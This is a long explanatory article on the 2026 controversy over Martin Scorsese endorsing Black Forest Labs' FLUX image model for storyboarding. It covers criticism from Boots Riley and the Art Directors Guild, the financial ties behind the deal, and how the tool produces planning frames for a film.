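# The Art Directors Guild and Boots Riley against Martin Scorsese's endorsement of an AI company

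## What happened in June 2026, and who was involved

On 2 June 2026 Black Forest Labs, a German company that develops image-making AI, announced that the American film director Martin Scorsese was working with it as an adviser. The company also released a video of him using its software, FLUX, to make a storyboard, a sequence of images that plans a scene shot by shot. The director Boots Riley attacked the arrangement on social media the next day. On 9 June the Art Directors Guild, the union whose members design film sets and draw storyboards, accused Scorsese of "turning his back on the human artists" who had helped make his films, and wrote of "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema."

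The dispute is about a planning tool, not anything an audience would see on screen. The critics still made five charges, which raise the questions of whether Scorsese lent his name for money, betrayed his collaborators, gave away work that belongs to union members, promoted a tool built on artists' work without their consent, and put those artists' jobs at risk.

### The two directors, the guild and the company

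Scorsese, who was 83 at the time, has made films for six decades, among them *Taxi Driver*, *Raging Bull*, *Goodfellas* and *The Departed*, which won him the Academy Award for best director. He also helped found The Film Foundation, which pays to restore old films, and many people in the film business regard him as a spokesman for cinema. He has adopted new technology before, shooting *Hugo* in 3D and using digital de-aging on the actors in *The Irishman*. At the Berlin film festival in 2024, he told reporters, "I don't think we should let the technology scare us," according to *R-AI-ging Bull*, Mouriquand's article for Euronews.

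Riley fronted the hip-hop group the Coup before he made films. He wrote and directed *Sorry to Bother You*, a comedy in which telemarketers go on strike, and *I Love Boosters*. He therefore criticized Scorsese as a fellow director who hires storyboard artists, rather than as someone who draws storyboards for a living.

The Art Directors Guild is Local 800 of IATSE, the union of stage and film crews. Its members include storyboard artists, concept artists, illustrators, set designers and production designers (Kaye, 2026, *Art Directors Guild Slams Martin Scorsese for "Turning His Back" on Artists*), as well as scenic artists, according to The Daily Beast. *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* (Piwoński, 2026), an article on the Polish site gram.pl, puts the membership at nearly 3,000. Dina Lipton is the guild's president.

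Black Forest Labs has its headquarters in Freiburg, Germany, and a second office in San Francisco. Robin Rombach, the chief executive, and Andreas Blattmann started it in 2024 with several colleagues. Rombach and Blattmann had been academic researchers in Germany before they joined the British company Stability AI, where they co-developed Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model that did much to start the public craze for generative AI. This history comes from *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, a profile by GTAI, the German government's agency for trade and investment. GTAI promotes German companies, so its praise is less reliable than its financial figures, which agree with other reports. Black Forest Labs (2025) announced on 1 December that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, including the new money. Fortune (2026) gave the same valuation in February,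 and it remains the last one reported.

Black Forest Labs is small for a company worth that much, with 70 employees by GTAI's count. Film is only one of its markets. Adobe, also an investor, has built FLUX into Photoshop. Deutsche Telekom uses the company's models in its marketing, and Mercedes-Benz has a partnership with the company for the same purpose. On *Visual intelligence for cinema*, the web page that introduced Scorsese, Black Forest Labs also pitched its models to architects, designers and engineers, and mentioned robotics. A famous director's approval could therefore help the company reach many more customers than the few people who make storyboards.

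### Storyboards, art departments and image models

A storyboard resembles a comic strip. Each frame stands for a shot and shows roughly where the camera is, who is in view and what moves. The drawing can be crude, because its purpose is to show the crew what the director has in mind. Some directors draw their own, some describe the scene to a storyboard artist, and many make a sketch and then pay an artist for a cleaner version.

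Storyboards are closely related to two other kinds of planning picture, concept art and previsualization. Concept artists design how a place, costume or object in a film will look, and may spend days on a single street or suit of armor that a storyboard artist would indicate with a few lines. Previsualization, or "previs", is a rough moving version of a scene, usually computer-made, that filmmakers use to plan camera, timing and action. Image generators blur these categories somewhat, because a request for a storyboard frame of a street may produce a finished-looking street, with architecture, weather and light that nobody on the production has yet designed.

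On a conventional production, those designs come from the art department, the crew who design and make a film's settings. The production designer heads the department and settles the overall look with the director and the cinematographer, who is in charge of camera and lighting. Art directors run the department day to day and make sure the designs are built on time and within budget. Set designers turn ideas into measured drawings that carpenters can work from. Illustrators paint the concept art, and graphic artists make the shop signs, newspapers, labels and letters that appear in the film. Scenic artists paint the finished surfaces, for example to make plywood look like marble. Most of this work starts in pre-production, the months before filming, which is the stage for which Scorsese recommended FLUX.

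FLUX is a family of generative image models, which are AI systems that make or edit pictures from text instructions or reference images. They learn to do this from a very large collection of captioned images. The founders of Black Forest Labs became known for a technique called latent diffusion. In simplified terms, developers compress each training image into a numerical code, add random noise to the code, and train a neural network to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. The trained network can then start with pure noise and a user's sentence. It removes the noise step by step to produce something that fits the sentence, and a decoder expands the result into a full picture.

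The user doesn't need to know how to draw, and the process takes seconds or minutes. But the network learned what a street or a low camera angle looks like from existing pictures, many of them made by people, which is the basis for the charge about consent.

### From the signing to the stalled talks

The company says Scorsese joined as a partner and adviser in 2025, according to a New York Times report cited in Complex's *Martin Scorsese Explains Why He's Embracing AI in Filmmaking*. He had therefore held the role for at least five months before the public heard of it.

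The New York Times also reported that Scorsese was introduced to Black Forest Labs through BroadLight Capital, an investment firm that his manager, Rick Yorn, co-founded. TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* repeated the account. When Black Forest Labs announced its big funding round in December 2025, it also disclosed an earlier round that it had kept quiet, and named BroadLight among the investors. BroadLight therefore already owned part of the company when Scorsese's endorsement appeared. This doesn't show what Scorsese himself received, if anything, but it does mean that the introduction came through a firm with a financial interest in the company.

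The announcement on Tuesday, 2 June consisted of a post on X (reproduced by Consequence), a page on the company's website, a written statement by Scorsese and a video of about two minutes. In the video, which he recorded in his New York office, Scorsese uses FLUX to storyboard a scene with a medieval street. In the statement, he recommends the tool as a faster way to show his design team what he sees in his head. The press covered the announcement within hours. Jezebel's *Martin Scorsese Promotes Generative AI for Storyboarding* (2026) appeared at 1:03 p.m. that day.

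Riley's posts followed on 3 June. He guessed that the company had paid Scorsese's family a great deal of money, and he posted his own stick-figure storyboards to show that a director can plan shots without AI. The A.V. Club's *Boots Riley, other artists light up Scorsese for his new AI deal* quoted Karla Ortiz, a concept artist on several Marvel films, who accused Scorsese of throwing every storyboard artist he had ever worked with "under the bus." Samuel Deats, a director of the animated series *Castlevania*, objected that the technology rests on "the stolen work of millions of artists." The guild made several of the same points a week later.

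Scorsese also had defenders, mostly fans. Some of those Mouriquand quoted argued that a director is not replacing cinema with AI by using it to show a cinematographer an idea more quickly.

Other well-known filmmakers had taken this step before Scorsese, and some had gone further. James Cameron, the director of *Avatar*, joined the board of Stability AI, where Rombach and Blattmann used to work, in 2024. Darren Aronofsky's studio has used AI to make a set of shorts about the American Revolution, and Steven Soderbergh used it for some scenes in a documentary about John Lennon. Both used AI to make images for audiences, whereas Scorsese spoke only of making images for the crew. Steven Spielberg is more guarded. He welcomes AI for chores such as location scouting but refuses to let it make final creative decisions. Guillermo del Toro wants nothing to do with it.

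Scorsese's more modest use of AI probably caused such an outcry partly because of his reputation. He had once said that Marvel's superhero films were not cinema, and according to Mouriquand, some critics brought up the remark and called him a hypocrite. His choice of example also mattered, because storyboarding is a paid trade with a union. The union responded on 9 June.

The guild titled its statement "Mr Scorsese, The Business Is Not in Flux", according to ThePrint, and published it on social media. The guild argued that FLUX depends on copyrighted work that the company probably took without permission, and that the idea that such a system could match the guild's artists is an insult to the way films get made. The guild appeared to be the first Hollywood union to respond, according to The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI*. Scorsese's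 representatives did not immediately reply to TheWrap's request for comment.

The statement was issued on 9 June, and ComingSoon's *Martin Scorsese's AI Support Draws Pushback From Art Directors Guild* gives that date too, but some outlets date it to 10 June. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, since Benjamin Lindsay's report for TheWrap went online at 00:33 UTC on 10 June, still late afternoon on 9 June in Los Angeles.

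A second mistake distorts the story more. The headline of NBC News Clone's *Martin Scorsese's promotion of AI company called a 'betrayal' by directors union*, an unofficial adaptation of an NBC News report, attributes the criticism to a directors' union, which would be the Directors Guild of America, a separate organization. A rebuke from that guild would have come from Scorsese's peers, whereas the Art Directors Guild represents people whom directors and producers hire, and who stand to lose work if directors follow his example.

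What happened next is less certain. Around 1 July Page Six, the gossip column of the New York Post, reported that Scorsese's team had tried to calm the dispute with a private phone call to Lipton. Piwoński, who relayed the story on 2 July via the film blog World of Reel, wrote that the director's representatives stressed his long and friendly relations with film crews and denied that he meant to belittle their work. The talks then stalled, and a planned second meeting never took place. People connected with the guild said that his choice of storyboards as the example had angered members most, since storyboard artists are among those who most fear that AI will replace them.

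This account of the call is thirdhand gossip-column reporting, and neither side appears to have confirmed the call publicly, so it deserves some caution, though it is plausible. If the account is right, Scorsese's representatives offered assurances of respect to people who were worried about their work, and it isn't surprising that the conversation stalled.

Since then, neither Scorsese nor the guild seems to have said anything more in public about the dispute. On 23 July Black Forest Labs (2026) presented FLUX 3, a model trained on video and audio as well as still images. On 10 November the company's website still listed Scorsese as an adviser.

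## What Scorsese endorsed: storyboarding with FLUX

Scorsese's endorsement consists of a written statement of fewer than 200 words and the two-minute video. Both deal with an old difficulty of directing, which is getting dozens of people to build, light and film what only the director can picture.

### The statement and the video

In the statement, which Black Forest Labs published in full, Scorsese wrote that he had been creating his own storyboards for 70 years and had always faced this problem, because "there are some things you have to see and feel." He wrote that FLUX lets him share what he is visualizing "more clearly and efficiently" with his production designer, "art designer" and cinematographer, who can then build on it. He said he had recently tried it on a scene and found it freeing to see the storyboard and share it immediately. He added that time costs money in pre-production,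 and that the tool had made the work faster without loss of quality or craft.

The evidence for these gains is thin. Scorsese mentioned one test on one scene, and neither he nor the company said how long it took, what it cost, or how the frames compared with his own drawings or a storyboard artist's. The partnership amounts to a testimonial, though Rombach told the New York Times that it was "a great proof point that this works," according to *Oscar Directors*, an article on the website of the film critic Emanuel Levy. The claim about speed is still plausible, because the software produces a picture in seconds.

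Stenzel's Entertainment Weekly article *Martin Scorsese endorses AI in filmmaking* (2026) gives the fullest account of the video. In it, Scorsese points to his head and asks how a director gets what is in there onto a set. He compares himself to a painter who has to get an image onto the canvas. He then describes a wintry town and a haggard cab driver, and pictures of them appear on the screen. Company staff typed the prompts while he gave instructions, according to PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs*.

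His phrase "less wear and tear on the crew", which sounds worse out of context, was about sparing a crew long hours on set and has little to do with whether anyone needs storyboard artists. *Oscar Directors* reports that he was discussing the famous shot in *Goodfellas* in which the camera follows the gangster Henry Hill through the Copacabana nightclub without a cut. The crew had to stage each small scene along the route. Scorsese said a tool like FLUX could help a director work all this out much more quickly and save production time.

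The example doesn't suit the tool very well, though. Far Out's *From auteur to AI shill*, a hostile commentary, quotes Scorsese as saying of the same shot that "you gotta see it." But such a shot is hard because of its timing. A waiter has to cross, or a door has to open, just as the camera arrives. Still pictures, whether drawn by a person or generated by a model, can show the order of events, but checking whether the timing works requires previsualization.

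The most contentious remark in the video is about working in private. In Stenzel's transcript, Scorsese says that "almost the ideal" would be to make a film "in your private room, in a way." TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Endorses AI Pre-Viz Software* has "the idea" instead of "the ideal", which makes it sound less like a wish. He goes on to say that the picture then passes to a crew of 50 or 100 people and "becomes alive." He wants more control over the plan before the crew receives it, and he wants to convey it with more than words. But a director who works with a storyboard artist isn't alone at that stage, and Scorsese's description leaves the artist out.

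Scorsese endorsed FLUX for planning scenes in pre-production, and he neither recommended nor ruled out other uses. Jezebel found no sign that he planned to use it beyond storyboarding, and PetaPixel read him the same way. This is a fair inference from what he said and did, though the statement also mentions "deeper and richer experiences for audiences," which is vague enough to cover almost anything.

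### How a director gets a frame from FLUX

The model in the video was FLUX.2, according to No Film School's *Martin Scorsese Embraces AI?* Black Forest Labs had released it in November 2025. The company's *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a system that combines two large neural networks. A vision-language model, which can interpret both text and pictures, reads the request. A "rectified flow transformer" then composes the image, including its spatial layout, materials and light. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes a third component, an encoder that compresses images and restores them.

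The process starts with a prompt. According to TheWrap, Scorsese asked for a "gnarled, old, almost medieval town" in the Caucasus, and the staff entered his description. A director can also attach a reference image, such as a photograph of a location.

The software starts from a compressed code of random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. The same seed, prompt and settings should give the same town again, while a new seed gives a different one. At each step, the transformer estimates how the code should change to become a picture that fits the prompt, and the software moves it part of the way. A step replaces the code *z* with *z* + *hv*, where *v* is the estimated direction of change and *h* is the size of the step. Black Forest Labs (2025) uses 50 steps in its sample code for FLUX.2 and suggests 28 as a good compromise between quality and speed.

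Scorsese's description, at least as the press quoted it, didn't specify how tall the houses were, what covered the roofs or where the light came from. A finished picture needs all of these details, so the model generated them from the starting noise and from patterns it had learned from existing images. Scorsese could accept or reject the result, but he hadn't chosen most of what was in it.

If he disliked something, he could use ordinary language to ask for a change. In an example from *FLUX.2 Image Editing*, part of Black Forest Labs' documentation, the user starts with a foggy hillside and asks for a warm, sunny day and a flock of birds over the treetops. The model produces a new version of the same hillside. A director could change the town from day to dusk in the same way, or clear the snow from the road.

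After the town, Scorsese described the driver's appearance in the video until he got a result that matched, according to TheWrap. The press accounts of the demonstration end about there. A storyboard would need several more frames showing the same man in the same town.

FLUX.2 handles this with reference images. It accepts up to eight through the company's programming interface and ten in its online playground. The user refers to them by number and says what to take from each. In another guide, Black Forest Labs combines a bathtub, coffee and a person from three separate pictures to show the person in a bath of coffee. For the cab, the director might supply the town as image 1 and the driver as image 2, then ask for a close-up of the driver through the windshield, with the street behind him. The next frame could use that close-up as a reference.

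This makes it easier to keep a face or a coat the same, but a reference image shows only what was in view. If the camera turns to the other side of the street, the model has to generate the houses there without a reference. The director would have to save the new image as another reference, or the houses might change in the next frame.

The director also still has to choose the shots. Phung (2026), in *CineVerse*, tested this with a different system, which generates frames for film scenes. In one example, a character named Lucy escapes from a train. The full prompt specifies four shots, including a close-up of a remote control and a long shot of Lucy in midair. When the researchers removed the descriptions of individual shots, the system produced nearly identical frames. A prompt for a town may produce an impressive image, but it doesn't break a scene down into shots.

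Far Out makes a more basic objection, that Scorsese praised the tool for getting past the limits of language, yet used it by describing things in words, just as he would have with a storyboard artist. This is true of the input, at least in the video, but the tool gives him a picture that he can correct a few seconds later. A storyboard artist can also make a rough sketch during a conversation, so the tool's main advantage is that it produces more finished pictures faster. FLUX.2 accepts images as well as text, so Scorsese could also have given it one of his own sketches, though no account of the video mentions that he did.

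### When a storyboard becomes concept art

If Scorsese has made storyboards for 70 years, he started at about 13, well before he directed a feature film. His pencil storyboards for the shootout near the end of *Taxi Driver* are well known. These rough drawings plan the sequence shot by shot, with simple figures and little detail in the rooms, which was enough to show where the camera should go.

This kind of sketch settles the framing and movement, often with arrows for the paths of the actors or the camera, but leaves the design open. It has too little detail for anyone to build a staircase from it. A photorealistic frame from FLUX shows a staircase with a specific banister, signs of wear in certain places, and light from one side. It may show less about movement, since a still has no arrows unless somebody adds them.

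Three versions of the same hypothetical frame, a cab arriving in the old town at night, show how far the distinction between storyboards and concept art goes.

In a stick-figure version like the boards Riley posted, a box with wheels might enter from the left, with rectangles for houses. This is purely a storyboard, because the production designer learns only that there are houses on both sides of the road.

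Whether a storyboard is also concept art depends on how the crew uses it. Suppose a storyboard artist makes a finished drawing of a street, with timbered houses, a church tower and snow on the roofs. It is still a storyboard if everybody understands the houses as placeholders, but it also becomes concept art if the director tells the production designer to build that street. The artist can help prevent confusion by drawing the cab carefully and the houses loosely, and by saying which details came from the director.

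The FLUX frame is harder to classify. It shows the cab and the houses with the same degree of finish, so the production designer can't tell from the picture whether Scorsese wanted a church tower or the model added one by chance. Scorsese could explain, or he could ask for a rough pencil style, which FLUX can also produce. If he does neither, the picture will probably influence the design even if he doesn't intend it to, because people who have seen a convincing town will find it hard to start from scratch.

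By this standard, much of what Scorsese showed in the video was concept art. The instructions that reporters quoted describe the character of a town and the looks of a driver, but don't mention a lens, a camera angle or a movement. Blistein's Rolling Stone article, *Absolute Cinema?*, has the same ambiguity. He defines storyboarding as the way filmmakers map out shots, but says the video shows Scorsese generating "visuals of what the town might look like." The statement also suggests concept art, because Scorsese wants to share the pictures with the production designer, among others, and the production designer decides what the town looks like.

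This also explains what FLUX offers a director who already draws. Scorsese's pencil drawings could always show his crew where the camera goes, but they were much less effective at showing weathered stone or winter light, which the software adds. FLUX therefore improves on his own boards mainly in the part of the work that concept artists do.

Directors have always shown their designers photographs, paintings and clips from other films to explain the look they want, and nobody calls them concept artists for it. A FLUX frame can serve the same purpose, and the designer remains free to depart from it. But a frame made to order, showing the film's own driver in its own street, looks much more like a decision than a photograph of some other town, which is obviously a reference.

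### The comparison with *Hugo* and *The Irishman*

Scorsese defended his interest in FLUX by recalling that he had used 3D for *Hugo* and de-aging for *The Irishman*. The de-aging let Robert De Niro, Al Pacino and Joe Pesci play their characters across several decades, as Driftzine (2026) notes. Both examples support his defense because he took up 3D in his late sixties and de-aging in his seventies, which shows that he doesn't adopt new technology only when a company asks him to.

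But the comparison is weak on the points that matter to the critics, for whom openness was never really the issue. De-aging altered performances that the three actors had given for that film, while FLUX generates new pictures after learning from other people's images. The older techniques also needed many additional specialists, such as 3D camera crews and visual effects artists, whereas Scorsese recommends FLUX because it saves time and effort.

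The contrast isn't complete, because a producer could have cast younger actors in *The Irishman*, so the de-aging arguably took a part from somebody. FLUX is also the more cautious choice in one respect. 3D and de-aging changed what audiences saw, but a storyboard never reaches the screen, so someone who worries only about the finished film has less reason to object to FLUX than to a digitally younger De Niro.

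### Whether he used it for *What Happens at Night*

Scorsese was shooting *What Happens at Night*, with Leonardo DiCaprio and Jennifer Lawrence, when the company released the video. Reports differ on whether he had used FLUX to prepare the film.

Blistein makes the most definite claim, writing that the video shows how Scorsese used FLUX while storyboarding the film, and the article's headline repeats it. Gizmodo's *Martin Scorsese Feels the Power of the Dark Side* cites the New York Times but says only that he has "apparently" started to use the technology for his next film, and nss magazine says "reportedly." *Oscar Directors* wrongly claims that Scorsese's own statement refers to a scene in an upcoming film; he wrote "a scene" and named no film. TheWrap called the matter unclear on the day of the announcement, and Lindsay still called it unclear a week later.

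The pictures in the video suggest that the storyboards may be for *What Happens at Night*. The film follows a couple who travel to a small European town to adopt a baby, and the video shows a wintry old town with a cab driver. Stenzel thought the image appeared consistent with the first look at the film. Dark Horizons' *Art Directors Are Not Happy With Scorsese* describes storyboards for a snow-bound period film and mentions *What Happens at Night* in the next sentence, but doesn't explicitly say they are the same film.

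The scene therefore probably came from *What Happens at Night*, but it remains "unclear," as TheWrap put it, whether the frames played any part in making the film. Scorsese wrote that the tool "allowed us to move faster" in pre-production, which sounds like work on a real production, though he could also have picked a scene he knew well for a demonstration. No report names a designer or cinematographer who received the frames, or a set based on them.

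### What FLUX 3 added

When Scorsese endorsed the company, its current model was FLUX.2. Seven weeks later, the company presented FLUX 3, which can also make video. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026), the model generates clips of up to 20 seconds with sound. It can animate a starting frame or fill in the movement between several keyframes, which are pictures of chosen moments. The company also says that users can chain clips into sequences lasting several minutes, with reference images to help keep the characters the same.

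A director could therefore turn storyboard frames into previsualization. This comes closer to what Scorsese wanted for the Copacabana shot, although a convincing clip doesn't prove that a camera operator could get through a real kitchen in the same time.

Later versions gave users more control over single frames. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), from October, describes a smaller model that lets users draw boxes to set where things go in the picture. This is useful because showing where people and objects go in the frame is much of a storyboard's purpose. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a version that adds a brush for marking the area to change while the rest stays the same. It makes a small image in about three seconds for 1.5 or 3 cents, depending on the mode. At the higher price, 100 storyboard frames would cost $3,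 not counting the time spent writing prompts.

On the same page, the company recommends the model to studios for "concept art, storyboards and key art," the last being the images used in posters and other advertising. Scorsese's statement mentioned only storyboards.

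## Lending a name: Boots Riley's criticism

In posts on X on 3 June, reproduced in TheWrap's *Boots Riley Dresses Down Martin Scorsese for Endorsing AI Company*, Boots Riley objected that Scorsese was using his reputation to promote AI and trying to "push the industry toward it." He would have minded much less if Scorsese had made storyboards with FLUX without telling anyone. Riley wrote that his "vitriol is not about him using it," which he would probably have sneered at in private.

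### Using, recommending and owning

Much of the coverage conflated using an AI tool, recommending it, and owning part of the company that makes it. A director who uses a tool mainly affects a single film and the people who work on it. A director who recommends it is trying to influence other directors, so it matters whether the advice is sound. If the director also owns part of the company, they gain when others take the advice, which gives those directors a reason to discount it.

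A director can have a formal role at an AI company without using AI in his films. James Cameron joined the board of Stability AI in September 2024, but his next film, *Avatar: Fire and Ash*, came with a message telling audiences that its makers had used no AI, according to TheWrap. Scorsese has used FLUX, at least for the video, and has recommended it. Whether he owns a stake in Black Forest Labs is unknown.

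### What Riley posted

Riley's best-known post begins, "My guess: at 83, they gave his family a gang of money." He guessed that Scorsese wanted the income for his family and expected AI to "fall on its face anyway," and so didn't care what he was promoting. Riley added, in cruder words, that if this was wrong, he thought even less of Scorsese.

Riley's guess that Scorsese took money for something he expected to fail is therefore the more forgiving of his two explanations. That would be cynical but wouldn't do film much harm. Riley thought it was worse if Scorsese meant what he said, because then he was seriously trying to change how people make films. Either way, Riley's criticism doesn't depend on the money.

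In other posts, Riley wrote of the AI companies, "They need him," and claimed that a trillion dollars of spending on generative AI was "not saving anyone or changing film yet." He also mocked the idea that filmmakers had lacked the tools to be creative before AI and shared his own crude storyboards.

Together, Riley's posts amount to an argument that generative AI has cost a fortune and done little for film, and that directors can plan their shots without it. On this view, the technology hasn't won filmmakers over on its merits, so the companies that sell it have to borrow the reputation of someone like Scorsese, who has let them.

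Riley's argument also assumes that more AI would be bad for film, a claim he barely defended in these posts. If FLUX harmed nobody, recommending it would be no worse than recommending a camera, even for a large fee. Other critics did allege harm, accusing the company of exploiting artists' work and threatening their jobs.

### What is known about the money

The best-documented financial link is the introduction through BroadLight Capital, an investor in Black Forest Labs that Scorsese's manager, Rick Yorn, co-founded. Rick's brother Kevin is also a co-founder, and the Milken Institute's short biography, *Kevin Yorn*, credits him with using his network for "strategic marketing for portfolio companies." An endorsement from Scorsese would fit that description well, but the phrase is ordinary business language and the biography doesn't connect it with Scorsese.

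Rick Yorn could gain from the deal through his firm's stake, which becomes more valuable if the company does well, and through the commission that managers normally take on their clients' earnings. This is a conflict of interest, although his advice may still have been good. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that another investor, Michael Ovitz, also has a personal connection to Scorsese. Ovitz founded the talent agency CAA and used to be Scorsese's neighbor. Gizmodo's writer thought Scorsese "probably" listened to Ovitz, but offered no evidence.

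Nobody has disclosed what Scorsese himself received. Black Forest Labs calls him an adviser on the web page that carries his statement, and doesn't mention pay, shares or BroadLight there. Barnes's New York Times report, *Martin Scorsese Joins AI Start-Up Black Forest Labs as Partner and Adviser*, also calls him a "partner," which could mean that he holds shares or simply that he works with the company. The Playlist's *Boots Riley Excoriates Martin Scorsese On Social Media* refers to "Scorsese's investment in Black Forest Labs," but gives no amount, and "investment" may not be literal.

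Riley's "tens of millions" isn't absurd for a company this size. Start-ups often pay advisers in shares, and at the company's $3.25 billion valuation, a $20 million stake would be about 0.6% of it. The same sum in cash would be a fifteenth of the $300 million it raised in December 2025. But these figures only show what the company could have afforded. Scorsese may have received far less, or nothing, and Riley called his theory a guess.

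Some evidence suggests that Scorsese was not simply selling out. The Playlist argues that doing so would be out of character for a director who has always valued artistic control. That is a little generous, since he has done advertising, including a Super Bowl commercial for Squarespace in 2024. His earlier remarks on technology are better evidence. Gizmodo recounts that in 2023 he said he hoped new technology and younger people would help cinema "evolve itself into a new form." In Berlin in 2024, he urged filmmakers to control the technology and not become slaves to it.

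Both remarks came before Scorsese joined the company in 2025, so his interest in new technology seems genuine. At the Taormina film festival that year, he advised people to learn whatever new tool came along, provided the result had a human heart, but he may already have been an adviser by then. His interest doesn't fit Riley's picture of a man who expected AI to fail, though he could still have been paid well for the endorsement.

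Scorsese's written statement is weaker evidence of what he thinks than the video. Landymore, in *Film Community Aghast as Martin Scorsese Extolls AI Startup*, thought the statement read more like a company-approved release than like Scorsese in an interview, and Gizmodo noted that he didn't speak to the New York Times directly. In the video, he talks at some length about his own films, though the company presumably chose what to keep.

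Riley's complaint about Scorsese is consistent with having taken a technology company's money himself. Amazon paid for his series *I'm a Virgo*, which cost $50 million according to Filmmaker Magazine's *Personal Effects*. Riley used the show to attack corporate power, and making it is different from appearing in an advertisement for an Amazon product.

### Whether the company needed him

Black Forest Labs already had large customers, including Adobe, and had just raised hundreds of millions of dollars, so it didn't need Scorsese's endorsement to stay in business. Riley's claim is more plausible if limited to film, where a director who used AI openly could expect angry posts from artists and possibly trouble with the crew.

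Scorsese's approval could make using FLUX easier to defend. A director who wanted to try it could tell a skeptical production designer that Scorsese uses it too. A producer who wanted cheaper storyboards could use the same argument on a reluctant director, and a studio executive might find it easier to approve the software. They would need to believe that FLUX had become respectable, but not that it was especially good.

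An endorsement can also inform people, if an experienced user explains what a tool does well and badly. Scorsese explained little of this in his, so its main value to the company was probably respectability.

Several journalists thought the endorsement mattered or would matter. Barnes wrote that Hollywood had "just hit the tipping point in its acceptance of artificial intelligence." Landymore called Scorsese's support "a big victory for the industry." Far Out argued that Scorsese could easily have used the software quietly, so using it so publicly suggests that he wants Hollywood to adopt it. The company certainly wants that. Scorsese may have had the same aim, or he may have regarded the video as part of an adviser's job.

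Showing that Scorsese changed anyone's behavior would take more evidence than this. The best evidence would be directors or producers who started using AI storyboards after June 2026 and cited him as a reason, or studios that cited him when they relaxed their rules. Figures on how many productions used such tools before and after the endorsement would also help, but they would have to account for improvements in the software and for growth that was probably happening anyway. Nobody seems to have published such evidence.

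A director who saw the backlash against a filmmaker as admired as Scorsese might decide to avoid AI, or to use it without saying so. In the second case, the endorsement could have made AI use both more common and harder to detect.

So Riley was right that Scorsese lent his reputation to an effort to sell AI to filmmakers. Whether it worked is still unknown.

### Other directors for and against AI

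Scorsese was far from the first to take this step, which limits how much of any change in Hollywood can be attributed to him. Cameron is the closest parallel, because he also took a formal position at a company that makes image models. According to Mouriquand, Cameron said on a podcast in 2025 that the cost of effects-heavy films had to be halved by letting artists finish shots twice as fast.

Darren Aronofsky was using AI for finished films by 2025. *Ancestra*, a short from his studio, premiered at the Tribeca festival on 13 June that year, and the series about the American Revolution followed. In *Could AI make a Scorsese movie*, a conversation from around the time of the premiere, Aronofsky recalled asking Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, how far AI prompts were from producing a masterpiece of Scorsese's standard. Hassabis wasn't sure it would ever happen.

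Steven Soderbergh's Lennon documentary had also appeared by the time of Scorsese's announcement. In September 2026, three months after the endorsement, Danny Boyle said that his Netflix film *Ink* had "about 30 seconds" of AI images, which animate photographs (Murphy, 2026, *Danny Boyle Used AI for New Film 'Ink'*). But Boyle's film must have been well advanced by June, so it is poor evidence of Scorsese's influence.

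Ruimy (2026), in *Boots Riley on Martin Scorsese's AI Embrace*, names a dozen filmmakers who are "exploring or engaging with AI," including Michael Mann, Werner Herzog, George Miller and Doug Liman. Longer lists like this need some caution, because the phrase could cover anything from curiosity to making a whole film with AI, and Ruimy doesn't explain what Liman has done.

In June 2026, TheWrap listed Seth Rogen and Guillermo del Toro among the opponents. Shortly before that, Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of the hit *Backrooms*, told The Australian that he would probably make generative AI disappear forever if he could. He doesn't enjoy using it creatively, though he is interested in making art about it. Scorsese, who favors AI, is 83, so the disagreement isn't simply generational.

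Demi Moore, who plays the fashion designer in Riley's *I Love Boosters*, doesn't entirely agree with him either. While on the Cannes jury in May 2026, she said that resisting AI "is a battle that we will lose" and that it was more valuable to find ways of working with it.

### Whether AI had changed film

Riley gave no source for his trillion-dollar figure. Most of the money went into data centers and general-purpose models, so the total is a poor measure of what the film industry got in return. His claim that AI hadn't changed film is easier to check.

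If he meant the big films that most people see, he was largely right. *Avatar: Fire and Ash* was advertised as made without AI, and even Boyle's later film used it for only half a minute.

But some people were already generating whole films with AI. *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute AI-generated action film, had just appeared at the Cannes marketplace, where companies buy and sell films. A week after Riley's posts, Tribeca was due to show *Dreams of Violets*, a 75-minute AI-generated docudrama about civilian resistance in Iran. Mouriquand quotes the festival's co-founder, Jane Rosenthal, who defended the film by saying that its director, Ash Koosha, had no other way to tell the story in two months. If she was right, AI had at least made it possible to finish this film that quickly.

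Audiences also can't see much of what AI does in a film. In early 2025, *The Brutalist* drew criticism over reports that its makers had used AI to improve Adrien Brody's Hungarian and to produce some architectural drawings. The critic Sean Fennessey, who discusses the case in *Can A.I. Complicate a Filmmaker's Legacy* (2026), concluded at the time that anyone who rejected every film that used AI would find it "virtually impossible" to enjoy new features, though he would prefer that nobody had invented the technology. AI use in storyboards is even harder to detect than a corrected accent, because storyboards never reach the screen.

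By saying "yet", Riley allowed for change. His claim is also slightly at odds with his anger, because if AI will never do much in film, promoting it should do little damage. He could reply that producers may cut budgets and crews hoping a tool will work, and that the people they let go are no better off if it then fails.

### Riley's stick figures

Riley also posted his own amateurish storyboards to show that AI was unnecessary, according to The A.V. Club. He said the stick figures were enough to visualize the shots and explain them to other people, although he later paid an artist for something more polished. "You don't have to use AI to do this shit," he concluded.

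*Castlevania* director Samuel Deats, who draws for a living, made a similar point. He wrote that it takes him "literally seconds" to storyboard a shot, according to *Martin Scorsese gets backlash after endorsing 'creatively freeing' AI*. Landymore quotes a game developer and self-described "poor artist" who gained the confidence to show illustrators rough drawings after seeing Scorsese's own storyboards for *Taxi Driver*.

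These examples prove that a director doesn't need AI to make a storyboard, which Scorsese, who has drawn his own for 70 years, never disputed. He said that FLUX was faster and showed his ideas more clearly. Neither Riley nor the company has tested the claim about clarity, which would require giving the same crew a rough board and a generated frame of the same scene and finding out which one they understood better.

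Riley's experience on *I Love Boosters* supports both sides. Before he sold the film, he drew stick-figure boards of its chase scene because he expected financiers to assume it would cost millions. The boards showed that he could shoot it in about 20 setups (separate arrangements of the camera and lights). Crude drawings were enough for this because he could count setups without showing what the buildings looked like. But by his own account, the drawings also scared people, who wondered whether he was really the director.

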